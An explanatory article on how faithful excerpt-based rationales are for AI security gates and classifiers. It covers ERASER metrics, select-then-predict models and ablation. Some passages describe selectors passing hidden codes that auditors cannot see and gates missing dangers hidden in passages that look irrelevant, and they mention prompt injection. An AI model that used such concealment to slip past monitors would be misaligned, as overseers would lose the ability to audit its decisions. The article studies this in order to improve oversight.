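# How faithful are excerpt-based justifications for automated AI security decisions?

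## What an excerpt-based justification is, and what makes one faithful

An excerpt-based justification is a short passage that a system copies word for word from the input to an automated decision and stores as the reason for that decision. Researchers in natural language processing call this an extractive rationale. The decision, or verdict, is an output such as allow, block or escalate, often with a probability. In computer security, AI models now return verdicts on whether an agent may run a command, whether a message is an attack, and whether an analyst needs to look at an alert. Reviewers cannot reread every input in full, so they may see only a line or two of quoted text.

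Excerpts have advantages over reasons that a model writes in its own words. They are short, and a program can check that they appear in the input. But even an accurately quoted excerpt misleads the person who relies on it if the model reached its verdict because of some other part of the input.

### A worked case

Take a company whose AI agent can run commands on the company's computers. Before each command runs, a gate (a program that allows or blocks the agent's actions) sends a description of it to a model. For one command the description has five sentences:

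- (A) The user asked the agent to share build logs.
- (B) The command uploads a folder to a destination outside the company.
- (C) The folder holds a password file.
- (D) The destination is not on the approved list.
- (E) The session began at 02:14.

The model returns a probability of 0.92 for "block", the gate blocks the command, and the record shows sentence C as the reason. The case and its numbers are invented, but the situation is ordinary. An engineer reading the record would probably accept it, since password files should not leave the company and this one was about to. But the record doesn't show whether the password file had any effect on the model's output.

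### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of an explanation that other researchers had often confused: plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Sentence C is highly plausible, but we don't know how faithful it is until someone tests the model.

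An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system whose developers add a component that writes explanations, and train it on explanations written by people. The component learns to produce text that resembles a human reason, but nothing in that training ties the text to the decision it is supposed to explain. The same could happen with excerpts if a company trains a model on the passages its analysts highlighted in old alerts. The model would learn to select the kind of passages analysts highlight, whether or not those passages affected its decision.

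They worry about what happens when a reader mistakes plausibility for faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. The engineer with the blocked upload is in a similar position, with less at stake. If the record had quoted the time of day, the engineer might have asked why that affected the gate's decision.

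On this account, two common ways of checking explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The first is asking people to rate the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The second is comparing the explanations with passages that experts marked as the correct reasons. But a model sometimes gives a wrong answer, or a right one for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation of such an answer should differ from the expert's.

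Showing that people work better with the explanations than without them doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful either. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their performance improves, even though the highlights carry no information about which words the model relied on. A security team that judged its excerpts by how quickly analysts closed their cases could likewise mistake useful excerpts for faithful ones.

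Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Researchers had mostly treated it as a yes-or-no property and shown that one method after another is unfaithful on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because the result is nearly certain in advance. An explanation approximates the model's process and loses information, so for some inputs it won't match the process. An excerpt of one sentence out of five is such an approximation. Every method would fail a strict standard, so an operator couldn't use that standard to choose between a method that fails rarely and one that fails all the time.

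The paper proposes asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for particular kinds of input, down to a single input. For the gate, this could mean that excerpts are reliable for commands with one obvious fault but unreliable for commands where several weak signs add up. An operator could then rely on excerpts for the first kind of command and investigate the second by other means. The paper leaves it to later research to define these degrees formally and to decide what level is good enough. This gap matters because a vendor can easily claim that a method is "mostly faithful", which means little unless the vendor also states the measure, the model and the kind of input.

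### Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap

The most widely used measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung, Jain, Rajani and colleagues published in 2020. It combines seven datasets, covering areas such as film reviews, fact-checking and reading comprehension, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. ERASER measures the plausibility of a model's excerpts by how much they overlap with the human markings. It measures faithfulness separately by ablation, which means removing part of the input and running the model again.

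Let x be the full input, r the excerpt, and x∖r the input with the excerpt taken out. Let j be the verdict that the model gives on the full input, and m(x)ⱼ the probability that it assigns to that verdict. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency gap = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the verdict's probability when the model no longer has the excerpt. A large fall suggests that the verdict depended on the excerpt. The sufficiency gap is the fall when the model has only the excerpt. A small gap is better, because it means the excerpt is enough to produce the verdict. (ERASER calls this measure "sufficiency", even though lower is better.) Either number can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the verdict became more probable without the excerpt, so the quoted text was counting against the verdict.

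Some methods score every word instead of picking out a fixed passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, compute the fall for each share, and average the results. This avoids rewarding a method for a lucky choice of length.

Three further runs of the gate's model supply the numbers for the worked case:

| Input to the model | Probability of "block" | What it gives |
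|---|---|---|
| All five sentences | 0.92 | The original verdict |
| All except C | 0.90 | Comprehensiveness of C: 0.02 |
| C alone | 0.35 | Sufficiency gap of C: 0.57 |
| All except E | 0.40 | Comprehensiveness of E: 0.52 |

The quoted sentence does badly on both measures. Removing it barely changes the output, and on its own it leaves the model well short of a block. Removing the hour lowers the probability of a block by 0.52, which is 26 times the effect of removing the sentence. The password file was in the folder and was a good reason to stop the upload, but the model's verdict depended mostly on the session starting in the middle of the night.

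As a result, the gate may block harmless files that a colleague uploads from another time zone. More seriously, it may allow a command that sends out a password file in the afternoon. If only sentence C were on record, the engineer would have no reason to test the gate further. The runs above give the engineer a strong reason to try the afternoon command, though they don't establish that it would go through, because deleting the hour is different from changing it to 14:02.

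The gate's verdict also depends on its thresholds. Suppose it blocks at 0.80 and above and asks a person between 0.30 and 0.80. It still blocks without C but asks a person without E, so the hour changed the verdict as well as the probability. If the blocking threshold were 0.91, however, the small fall from removing C would also turn a block into a question for a person. A record that includes comprehensiveness but not the threshold doesn't show whether removing an excerpt would change the verdict.

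The two measures are most useful together. A faithful excerpt can have low comprehensiveness when the input is repetitive. If another sentence also mentioned the passwords, removing C would leave that information in place, and the probability would stay high even if the decision depended on the passwords. But C alone should then produce a high probability too. It produces 0.35, so simple repetition doesn't explain the low comprehensiveness.

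The model might need the hour plus either C or D to block, so that removing C or D alone changes little and removing both changes a lot. Testing sentences one at a time cannot detect this. Such testing assumes that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and list it among three that evaluations of faithfulness rely on, but they do not endorse it. The missing run with E alone leaves a similar gap, because the hour may have had its large effect only in combination with an outside upload. Researchers also disagree about whether a text with a piece cut out is a fair test of a model. The numbers are better evidence of what caused the verdict than the look of the excerpt, but they do not fully explain it.

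### Four questions about any excerpt

A reader can ask at least four questions about an excerpt, and each needs a different check. Much of the confusion about excerpts comes from treating a good answer to one as a good answer to another.

| Question | How to check | Sentence C | Sentence E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it really in the input? | Compare the text | Yes | Yes |
| Is it relevant? | Ask someone who knows the task | Yes | Slightly |
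| Would it justify the verdict? | Apply the company's policy | Yes, together with B | No |
| Did it cause the verdict? | Change the input and run the model again | Hardly | Largely |

The easiest check is whether the quoted words appear in the input. A program can search for the exact string, allowing for differences in spacing and character encoding. This is useful because a language model can alter or invent a quotation when it writes one out. But it is also the check most likely to give false confidence, since a system can always pass it by quoting random parts of the input.

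Relevance depends on subject matter. A sentence about password files is relevant to whether an upload is safe, unlike a sentence about the colour of the user's desktop. The time, 02:14, is a borderline case. Unusual hours are a recognised warning sign in security work, so a person might reasonably mention it.

Justification depends on a standard outside the model, such as the company's rules. Those rules presumably forbid sending password files to outside destinations, so B and C together justify the block, while no sensible rule forbids working at night. The sufficiency gap measures how this particular model behaves, not whether an excerpt justifies the decision. Sentence C has a gap of 0.57, yet the password file is still a good reason to stop the upload. If the hour alone had produced a probability of 0.90, its gap would be only 0.02, but it would still be a poor reason to block anyone.

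Only the question about cause concerns faithfulness. In the worked case, C justifies the block but did little to cause it, while E was the main cause but provides no justification. The block was correct, and someone deciding whether it should stand can work from the justification, but they would need to know the cause to decide whether to leave the gate running next month.

### Where these verdicts occur in late 2026

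One setting is alert triage. Detection software in a large organisation raises far more alerts than its analysts can investigate, so a model can sort them into those that need attention and those the system may close as false alarms. Analysts rarely return to a closed alert, so the excerpt in the closing note has to take the place of an investigation. Fraud checks and content filters are similar. A bank's model scores a payment, and the bank holds it if the score is high. A filter in front of a chatbot stops a message that appears to be an attempt to override the chatbot's instructions. The people affected by these decisions often want to know the reason, and the organisation may want to withhold some of it.

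Gates on agents' actions are the newest of these settings and the closest to the worked case. OpenAI's shell tool lets a model work in a command-line terminal. OpenAI warns developers that running arbitrary commands can be dangerous, and tells them to isolate the environment, allow or block specific commands where possible, and log the tool's activity for auditing. The monitoring company Datadog offers AI Guard, which checks each prompt and tool call before the agent acts on it. The developer's program sends AI Guard the conversation so far at every point that needs a check, so the service can evaluate a tool call in light of the user's request.

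Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper*, a tutorial from November 2026, describes a more detailed design, a gate built around the company's model Microsoft-Decision-1. The gate sends the model three pieces of text: the user's task, the context the agent read while planning, and the action it now proposes. Keeping the task separate from the context helps the model detect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in an email or web page. The model answers five closed questions in a single request. It gives the probabilities that the action is within the scope of the task, that it is destructive, and that it stems from injected instructions. It also rates the risk on a scale from low to critical and gives a verdict: allow, ask a human, or block. Ordinary code then applies thresholds to the probabilities and also runs a fixed rule check.

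A single excerpt cannot show some faults, whatever model is used. In one of the tutorial's examples, a user asks the agent to refund one damaged item priced at $45, and the agent proposes a refund of $450. The fault is the mismatch between two numbers in two different fields. Quoting only "$450.00" would not show a reviewer what was wrong, and quoting only "$45" would show even less. An excerpt for this verdict needs at least two passages, and the reviewer still has to compare them.

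### Decision models and the missing reason

Microsoft-Decision-1 is a decision model, a class of product that appeared in the autumn of 2026. Decision models return a typed answer, such as a yes/no probability, a choice from a list or a score, instead of generating text. The startup TypeSafe AI opened early access to its model, Jev, on September 14. Its founder, Almeida, argues in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that generated prose is a poor fit for software that has to act on a model's output, because the software must parse the prose and guard against anything unexpected in it. He lists guardrails and the detection of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) among Jev's uses.

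According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation, a developer sends Jev a "state" (the material to judge) and one or more questions of three types. A "noul" question returns a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. A "choice" question returns one option from a list, and a "score" question returns a position on a rubric, both with probabilities and a measure of confidence. Almeida acknowledges that Jev "gives up string generation", and claims that in return it cannot hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that the model cannot invent anything in free text, but it can still return the wrong answer.

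Larger companies followed within weeks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026), dated October 1, announced two open-source decision models, Clef and Clef-flash, and a platform where developers can fine-tune them on their own data. The models handle yes/no, multiple-choice and ranking tasks on text, images and video, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026). OpenAI's Decisions API became generally available on October 22. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) says it applies the GPT-6 Luna model to questions with bounded answers, at up to ten times the speed of the company's standard interface to the same model. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, the programmer Willison (2026) notes that the API supports the same three types of question as Jev. When he asks whether a photograph contains any mammals, the API returns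 a label for the type of question, a name, and a probability of 0.0.

Answers of this kind don't include a reason. Microsoft says its model "does not generate prose or explanations" and presents this as an advantage, because code can log and audit a number more easily than a paragraph. The makers of Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 also describe their probabilities as calibrated, which means that about 92 in 100 answers with a probability of 0.92 should be correct. Calibration is valuable in a gate, but it doesn't show what the model relied on. A model that relied on the hour of the day could be well calibrated if night-time sessions were more dangerous in the cases used to check it.

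The same goes for stability. Microsoft reports that its model's answers never flipped when testers reworded, reversed or shuffled the options, and that they flipped 1.3% of the time on average across a wider set of changes. These results show that the verdict doesn't depend on trivial features of the question, but they don't show which features of the input it does depend on. For example, a gate that blocked everything after midnight would be extremely stable, even though it based those blocks only on the time.

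Any excerpt filed with a decision model's verdict must therefore come from a separate step. An operator could ask the decision model a further question about each sentence, such as "Is sentence C a reason to block this command?" TypeSafe AI explains that Jev evaluates every question in isolation, so it would judge the input afresh, without access to its verdict. The operator would learn whether the model rates the password file as a reason to block, which is closer to a justification for the verdict than to its cause.

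A second model could choose the excerpt, such as a general language model that receives the five sentences and the verdict and picks the sentence that best supports it. Cloudflare has also released an extraction model, which *Introducing Clairic, a new System One class of extraction models* (2026) describes as able to extract, compute, estimate and forecast from unstructured inputs. An operator could use a model like this for the same task. Either way, the excerpt reflects how the second model processed the input. For the blocked upload, a second model would quite likely choose sentence C, for the same reason an engineer would, and the record would omit the hour.

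Ablation avoids this problem because it tests the model that produced the verdict. It suits decision models because they return the probability that the ERASER formulas need and are cheap to run. Microsoft and TypeSafe both charge $0.042 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). At that price, a gate with a 400-token input could repeat the call five times, leaving out a different one of the five sentences each time, for less than a hundredth of a cent in total. An operator could also choose the excerpt first and send the decision model nothing else. The model could then use the hour only if the excerpt contained it.

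## Deciding from the excerpt alone

The hour could affect the verdict on the blocked upload because the model had read it. A select-then-predict model rules this out by splitting the work between two modules. The selector reads the whole input and picks an excerpt. The predictor receives only the excerpt and returns the verdict.

Unlike ablation, this design doesn't depend on an estimate made after the verdict. The excerpt is the predictor's entire input, however large or opaque the predictor is, and an auditor can confirm this by checking the code that connects the two modules. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this advantage "certification of exclusion", meaning that text outside the excerpt contributes nothing to the prediction. The split also helps people contest a verdict. As Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations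 with their Social Attribution*, they can object that the selector left out something important or that the excerpt doesn't support the verdict. Developers can sort the system's errors in the same way.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

Most of these systems descend from one that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) described in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their selector gives each word a probability of selection and then draws a 1 or a 0 for it. The resulting row of ones and zeros is called a mask. Words with a 1 go to the predictor, which computes its answer from them alone. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Both modules learn from texts paired with correct answers, as an ordinary classifier would, by minimising a single cost:

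cost = (predictor's answer − correct answer)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches in the mask)

The squared error rewards the selector for passing on enough text to get the answer right. The λ₁ penalty keeps the excerpt short. The λ₂ penalty counts the places where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back, which discourages scattered words. An unbroken phrase in the middle of a text has two such changes, while three separate words have six. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂.

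To train a neural network, a program normally works out how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. This works for the predictor but not directly for the selector, because a word is either in the excerpt or out of it. An exact solution would average the loss over every possible mask, but a text of 145 words, the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, has more than 10⁴³ masks. They instead draw a few masks for each text, compute the loss for each, and make the masks with lower loss more probable. The method is workable but noisy. Each mask gets a single loss, so a useful word can become less probable because it was drawn together with useless ones. The predictor is also changing during training, as it adapts to the excerpts it receives.

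Lei and colleagues tested the system on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users write one text and separately rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste. The system trained on the texts and ratings alone. To check its selections, the researchers used 994 reviews in which people had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. The selector kept between 7% and 14% of the text, and 96.3% of the words it chose for appearance came from the right sentences, compared with 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Choosing words by their attention weights gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. The system's predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as those of a model that read the full reviews.

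These figures measure plausibility. The claim of faithfulness rested on the design, and the experiment didn't test it. The task was also fairly easy. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out that each aspect often gets a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a selector can score well by finding the sentence on the right topic.

### Training them separately

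*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRESH, a method that avoids the noisy search. FRESH first uses an ordinary classifier, trained on full texts, to score the importance of every word. The scores can come from attention weights, for instance, or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text. Finally, the developer trains a new classifier on only these snippets, and this classifier gives the verdicts.

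The importance scores don't have to be faithful, because the first classifier doesn't give the verdict. It may have relied on quite different words from the ones that scored highly. Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with a classifier given the full text and with the jointly trained system of Lei and colleagues. The scores below are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

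| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a film, from one sentence | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of a news item | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Result of a medical trial, from the abstract | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opinion of a film, from a full review | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Whether an answer about a passage is true | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

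The table gives the best variant of each method on each task, which slightly inflates both methods' scores. FRESH comes within 0.03 of the full-text score on three of the tasks, and its scores vary much less between training runs than the jointly trained system's. Across five runs that differed only in their random starting point, the jointly trained system scored between 0.49 and 0.83 on the film sentences when it had to select an unbroken passage, while the best FRESH variant scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

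Other researchers have kept joint training but smoothed the choice of words so that ordinary gradients can pass through it. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) proposed one such method, but Jain and colleagues found that a variant's scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 on the news task. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) combines a different smoothing technique with distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another.

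Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot explain why the selector chose a particular snippet. The main objection to the whole approach is based on this limitation.

### A selector that has already decided

The predictor sees only the excerpt, but the selector sees the whole description. Suppose a company trains a gate this way, and every description the gate checks contains both "the" and "a". The selector reads all five sentences about the upload and reaches its own verdict, then selects "the" if the verdict is "allow" and "a" if it is "block". The predictor soon learns which verdict each word stands for. If the selector's verdicts are all correct, the gate is perfectly accurate, but the recorded reason for blocking the upload is "a".

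The guarantee still holds here, because the predictor used only the one word it received. But the selector may have chosen that word because of the hour, and there is no way to tell from the record. The sufficiency gap doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is zero when the predictor gives the same answer from the excerpt as the whole system gave from the full input.

Training can even favour a code of this kind. Lei and colleagues apply a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word and λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected text. They set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ at twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, selecting a single "a" in the middle of the text adds a penalty of 0.0015, which is 0.0003 for the word and 0.0012 for the two switches. Selecting sentences B and C, which justify the block and have 17 words between them, adds 0.0063. If both excerpts lead to the right answer,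 the penalty for the meaningless one is less than a quarter as large.

Yu and colleagues named this failure degeneration and found examples of it in systems trained on beer reviews. Their remedy is a third module that predicts the answer from the words the selector left out. Training penalises the selector when this module succeeds. That would catch the gate above, since everything relevant to the upload remains outside the excerpt. But Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how the selector can avoid the penalty by passing on all the relevant text along with the code. The predictor can then ignore the text and use the code.

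A selector can also encode its decision in excerpts that look sensible. Zheng and colleagues imagine a selector that uses an opaque classifier to decide whether a film review is positive, then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match. A reader would find these excerpts reasonable but learn nothing from them about how the classifier decided. A flexible enough network can learn the same behaviour in training without being designed to do so.

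Zheng and colleagues also tested how well people understand real selectors. They replaced single words with near-synonyms in the input to two select-then-predict models trained on film-review sentences. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, the selected words changed in 23% of cases for one model and 34% for the other. They then showed graduate students who knew machine learning ten examples of a model's selections, and asked them to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. Unstable selections make it harder for a person to notice that a model uses a code, though they don't prove that it does.

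### What a reader takes the excerpt to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg divide these failures into two kinds. In a Trojan explanation, the excerpt carries information in a form the reader wouldn't think to check, such as the position of the selected words, their number, or the punctuation among them. With a dominant selector, the excerpt looks like a normal reason but had no part in the selector's decision. Their example is a film review that praises a history of Iran and regrets that the film is so short. The selector classes the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but passes on the word "disappointed". The predictor also classes the review as negative, and the system appears to have made an innocent mistake about one word. A gate could fail in the same way if it classed the upload as dangerous because of the hour but passed on the sentence about the password file.

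Jacovi and Goldberg tested for Trojan explanations by training a separate model to predict a system's verdicts from the mask alone, without the words. On long film reviews, where chance is 50%, it correctly predicted 69% of the verdicts from Lei and colleagues' system and 54% of those from FRESH. FRESH's masks were less predictive on four of the five datasets where they tested both systems. One likely reason is that FRESH's selector gets no feedback from the final classifier, so training has less opportunity to produce a code between the two. The experiment shows that the masks carry information about the verdict, but not that the predictors use it. Even a selector that doesn't encode the verdict would produce somewhat predictive masks if, for example, unhappy reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end.

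Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness isn't enough, because people who see an excerpt make assumptions about how the system produced it. They may assume it is a summary the system made before reaching a verdict, or evidence it picked out afterwards to support one. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an explanation has aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes the causal steps and those are the steps a reader would assume. Select-then-predict models don't guarantee that either assumption is true. The excerpt isn't a neutral summary if the selector had already reached a verdict, and it wasn't picked to support the predictor's verdict if that verdict came later.

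The proposed remedy, predict-select-verify, reverses the order. The predictor reads the full text and gives its verdict. A selector then looks for an excerpt, and the system accepts the excerpt only if the predictor gives the same verdict from it alone. The selector can no longer influence the verdict, and accuracy doesn't suffer. In the worked case, sentence C alone gave a probability of 0.35, below the blocking threshold of 0.80, so it would fail the check. If B and C together gave 0.85, they would pass, and the system could truthfully record that these two sentences are enough for this model to block the command.

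But this gives up the original design's advantage of keeping the hour from the predictor, and an excerpt of B and C doesn't show whether the hour also raised the probability. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend also having the user pick an excerpt that ought to support a different verdict. The system then searches for the shortest addition that restores the original verdict. In one test, a model had filed a news story about Siemens under science and technology instead of business. The search showed that the model would have been right without the headline, and that any one of three words in the headline was enough to cause the error. For the upload, a reviewer could start with A and B. If the model allows the command given only those two sentences but blocks it once E is added, the reviewer learns that the hour affected the decision.

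### Measuring the hidden code

Holvoet (2025) quantifies this objection in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The thesis compares the predictor with an outside model that reads the same excerpts but never trained with the selector. If the selector and predictor share a private code, the outside model can't use it. Holvoet defines the degree of unfaithfulness as the predictor's accuracy minus the outside model's accuracy.

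The main experiment uses FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model receives a claim and a document and answers whether the document supports or refutes the claim. A model trained on the documents alone reached an accuracy of 0.56, where guessing gives about 0.50, so the task is close to impossible without the claim. Holvoet then penalised the selector for choosing any word of the claim. The selector stopped choosing those words, but the system still reached an accuracy of 0.82 on validation data. The outside model scored 0.49 on the same excerpts, so the degree of unfaithfulness was 0.33. For one claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the excerpt consisted almost entirely of repetitions of the words "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", and the system answered correctly.

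Some systems cheated in much the same way without the penalty. Across training runs with different random starting points and excerpt length limits, the selector kept between 2% and 94% of the claim, and some runs that kept 4% or less still reached an accuracy of 0.85 or more. The outside model was trained on full texts but could still read some excerpts, scoring 0.84 on those from a system that kept 90% of the claim. Holvoet looked for the code in the excerpts and could not find it, so an auditor who reads excerpts one by one probably wouldn't find it either.

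To fix this, Holvoet penalises the system in training whenever its output differs from the outside model's output on the same excerpt. The average degree of unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 with excerpts of 10% of the text, and from 0.11 to 0.03 with excerpts of 20%, while accuracy changed little. Some improvement was likely because the penalty and the measure both depend on a model trained on full texts. The thesis also covers only one architecture and two datasets. The measure can't detect a dominant selector whose excerpts look sensible, which is a more serious limit for security work. If a selector passed on the password file whenever the session began late at night, the outside model might well block those commands too, and the degree of unfaithfulness would then be close to zero.

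### Cues that selection creates

Better training data isn't enough to prevent these failures. Liu and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat full stops as a sign of a positive review even if they are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Early in training, the selector may by accident pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, which makes them informative in the excerpts, though not in the full reviews. The predictor learns this connection, and its success then rewards the selector for strengthening it. In one example, which they describe as cherry-picked, the whole excerpt for a positive beer review is a single full stop.

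In one experiment, a selector was trained only to keep a random 10% of each review, with no incentive to choose useful words. A predictor trained on these excerpts reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same excerpts, so they contained little information about the rating. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had overfitted to accidental patterns, a problem that a developer could not detect from training accuracy alone.

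Their remedy uses an attacker, a second selector that looks for excerpts on which the predictor gives the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. Training then teaches the predictor to answer 50/50 on whatever the attacker finds. The attacks succeeded at a very high rate against ordinary predictors and about half the time, close to chance, against the retrained ones. On the appearance ratings, with 10% of the text selected, the overlap between the excerpts and human markings rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. So removing false cues doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, the overlap again measures plausibility, and the method doesn't show why the selector picks one meaningful passage over another.

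A different approach is to have the selector choose sentences without reference to the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote in 2020 that a selector could act as a true summariser if it had no access to the final task, but that no existing model had this property. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a system that comes closer. Three large language models label a report's sentences by which named features they support, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the labels. The selector therefore learns to find evidence for features rather than to help the classifier. A separate classifier then makes the prediction from the selected sentences, either alone or together with the full report. A gate could use a similar list of features, such as the destination of the data, the sensitivity of the files and the user's instructions. The hour would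 reach the predictor only if someone had put it on the list or it appeared in a selected sentence.

### The cost to a security gate

Using excerpts instead of full texts lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can increase errors by a large proportion. On the news task, FRESH scores 0.91 with excerpts, against 0.94 for full texts, so the shortfall from a perfect score grows by half. On the film sentences it nearly doubles. Shorter inputs don't always hurt. When Lei and colleagues searched a technical forum for similar questions, excerpts of about a third of the text gave slightly better results than the full body, because much of the body was irrelevant detail. But an attacker can put the important line of a command or log in the part that looks irrelevant.

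Deciding from the excerpt alone is likely to work worst when the danger lies in a combination of distant passages. For example, an agent might read a password file at step 12 to repair a login, as the user asked. At step 180 it packs its working folder into an archive, and at step 190 it uploads the archive to a supplier, also as asked. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the archive contains a copy of the passwords. A selector that scores steps one at a time would probably drop step 12. To keep it, the selector has to connect the file with the archive and the archive with the upload, which is the analysis that the design reserves for the predictor. The excerpt might then be excellent, but the record wouldn't explain the analysis behind the verdict.

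The usual training methods make such excerpts harder to obtain. In the cost function of Lei and colleagues, each additional separate passage brings two more switches, which with the values used above adds the same penalty as four extra words. The version of FRESH that selects an unbroken passage can't return steps 12 and 190 without everything in between. According to *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), the usual training objective also gives diminishing returns once the excerpt contains most of the real evidence. A selector that has found the upload and the archive may therefore gain little from adding the step that makes them dangerous.

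Evidence on tasks that combine several sentences is mixed. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task and the last in the table above, FRESH lost only 0.01, but the full-text model was itself weak, at 0.68. Jain and colleagues also asked people to do the task from unbroken excerpts. These readers were right 69% of the time with FRESH's excerpts, 65% with random ones and 87% with passages chosen by people, so FRESH's excerpts evidently left out much of what a person needs. Holvoet found a larger loss on MultiRC. The full-text model's accuracy was 0.74, while ordinary select-then-predict models reached 0.59 with a fifth of the text and 0.63 with two fifths.

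A gate blocks a command because of something in the input, but it allows one because it found nothing wrong anywhere, which no short excerpt can show. Jacovi and Goldberg list a related case among their Trojan explanations, in which the absence of evidence for every other class signals a default class. If the selector misses the dangerous passage, the predictor receives harmless text and allows the command, and the excerpt on file looks just like one for a safe command.

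An operator could reduce the risk by running a second model on the full input and sending disagreements to a person. If the full-text model gives "block" a probability of 0.92 while the predictor would allow the command based on its excerpt, the selector may have dropped something important. Or the full-text model may have been influenced by an irrelevant detail, such as the time of day, and the disagreement doesn't show which happened.

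## Removing text to find what changed the verdict

When a full-text model blocks a command that a select-then-predict model would allow, an operator can delete parts of the full text and rerun the full-text model to see what caused the block. If the model allows the command once the hour is deleted, it was relying on the hour. If it allows the command only after the mention of the password file is deleted, the select-then-predict model's selector probably dropped something important.

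If a piece of text caused the verdict, removing it should change the verdict. The operator only has to send inputs and read outputs, so they can test a model even when the vendor keeps its internals secret. The tests run after the verdict and don't alter it, so they don't reduce the model's accuracy.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the task context attribution. A context attribution method scores each source, which is a unit of the input such as a sentence, a document or a log event. The paper distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused an output, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support it. For the blocked upload, a contributive method should return the hour, and a corroborative method should return the password file.

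Contributive methods can find unexpected causes. In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a string of characters in a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the language model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but their method traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the hidden string.

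### Leave-one-out and the repeated warning

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The operator removes one source, runs the model, notes how far the verdict's probability falls, and puts the source back before removing the next. Each source's score is therefore the comprehensiveness it would have as the only excerpt. A record with 100 sources needs 101 runs, including the original one.

Leave-one-out works well when the danger comes from a combination of steps. If a full-text model blocks the agent's upload of the archived password file because it connected steps 12, 180 and 190, removing any one of them breaks the connection, so all three get high scores.

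The method fails when the input repeats itself. Suppose sentences P and Q both warn that an attachment contains malware. The model gives "block" a probability of 0.9 when the input contains either sentence or both, and 0.1 when it contains neither. Removing P leaves Q, so the probability stays at 0.9 and P scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Q scores 0 for the same reason. An operator who trusted these scores would conclude that neither sentence mattered, even though the warning raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

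Shapley values avoid this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Applied to text, the calculation starts from an empty input and adds the sources one by one, crediting each with the change in probability when it arrives. It then averages each source's credit over every possible order. With two sentences there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to P | Credit to Q |
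|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
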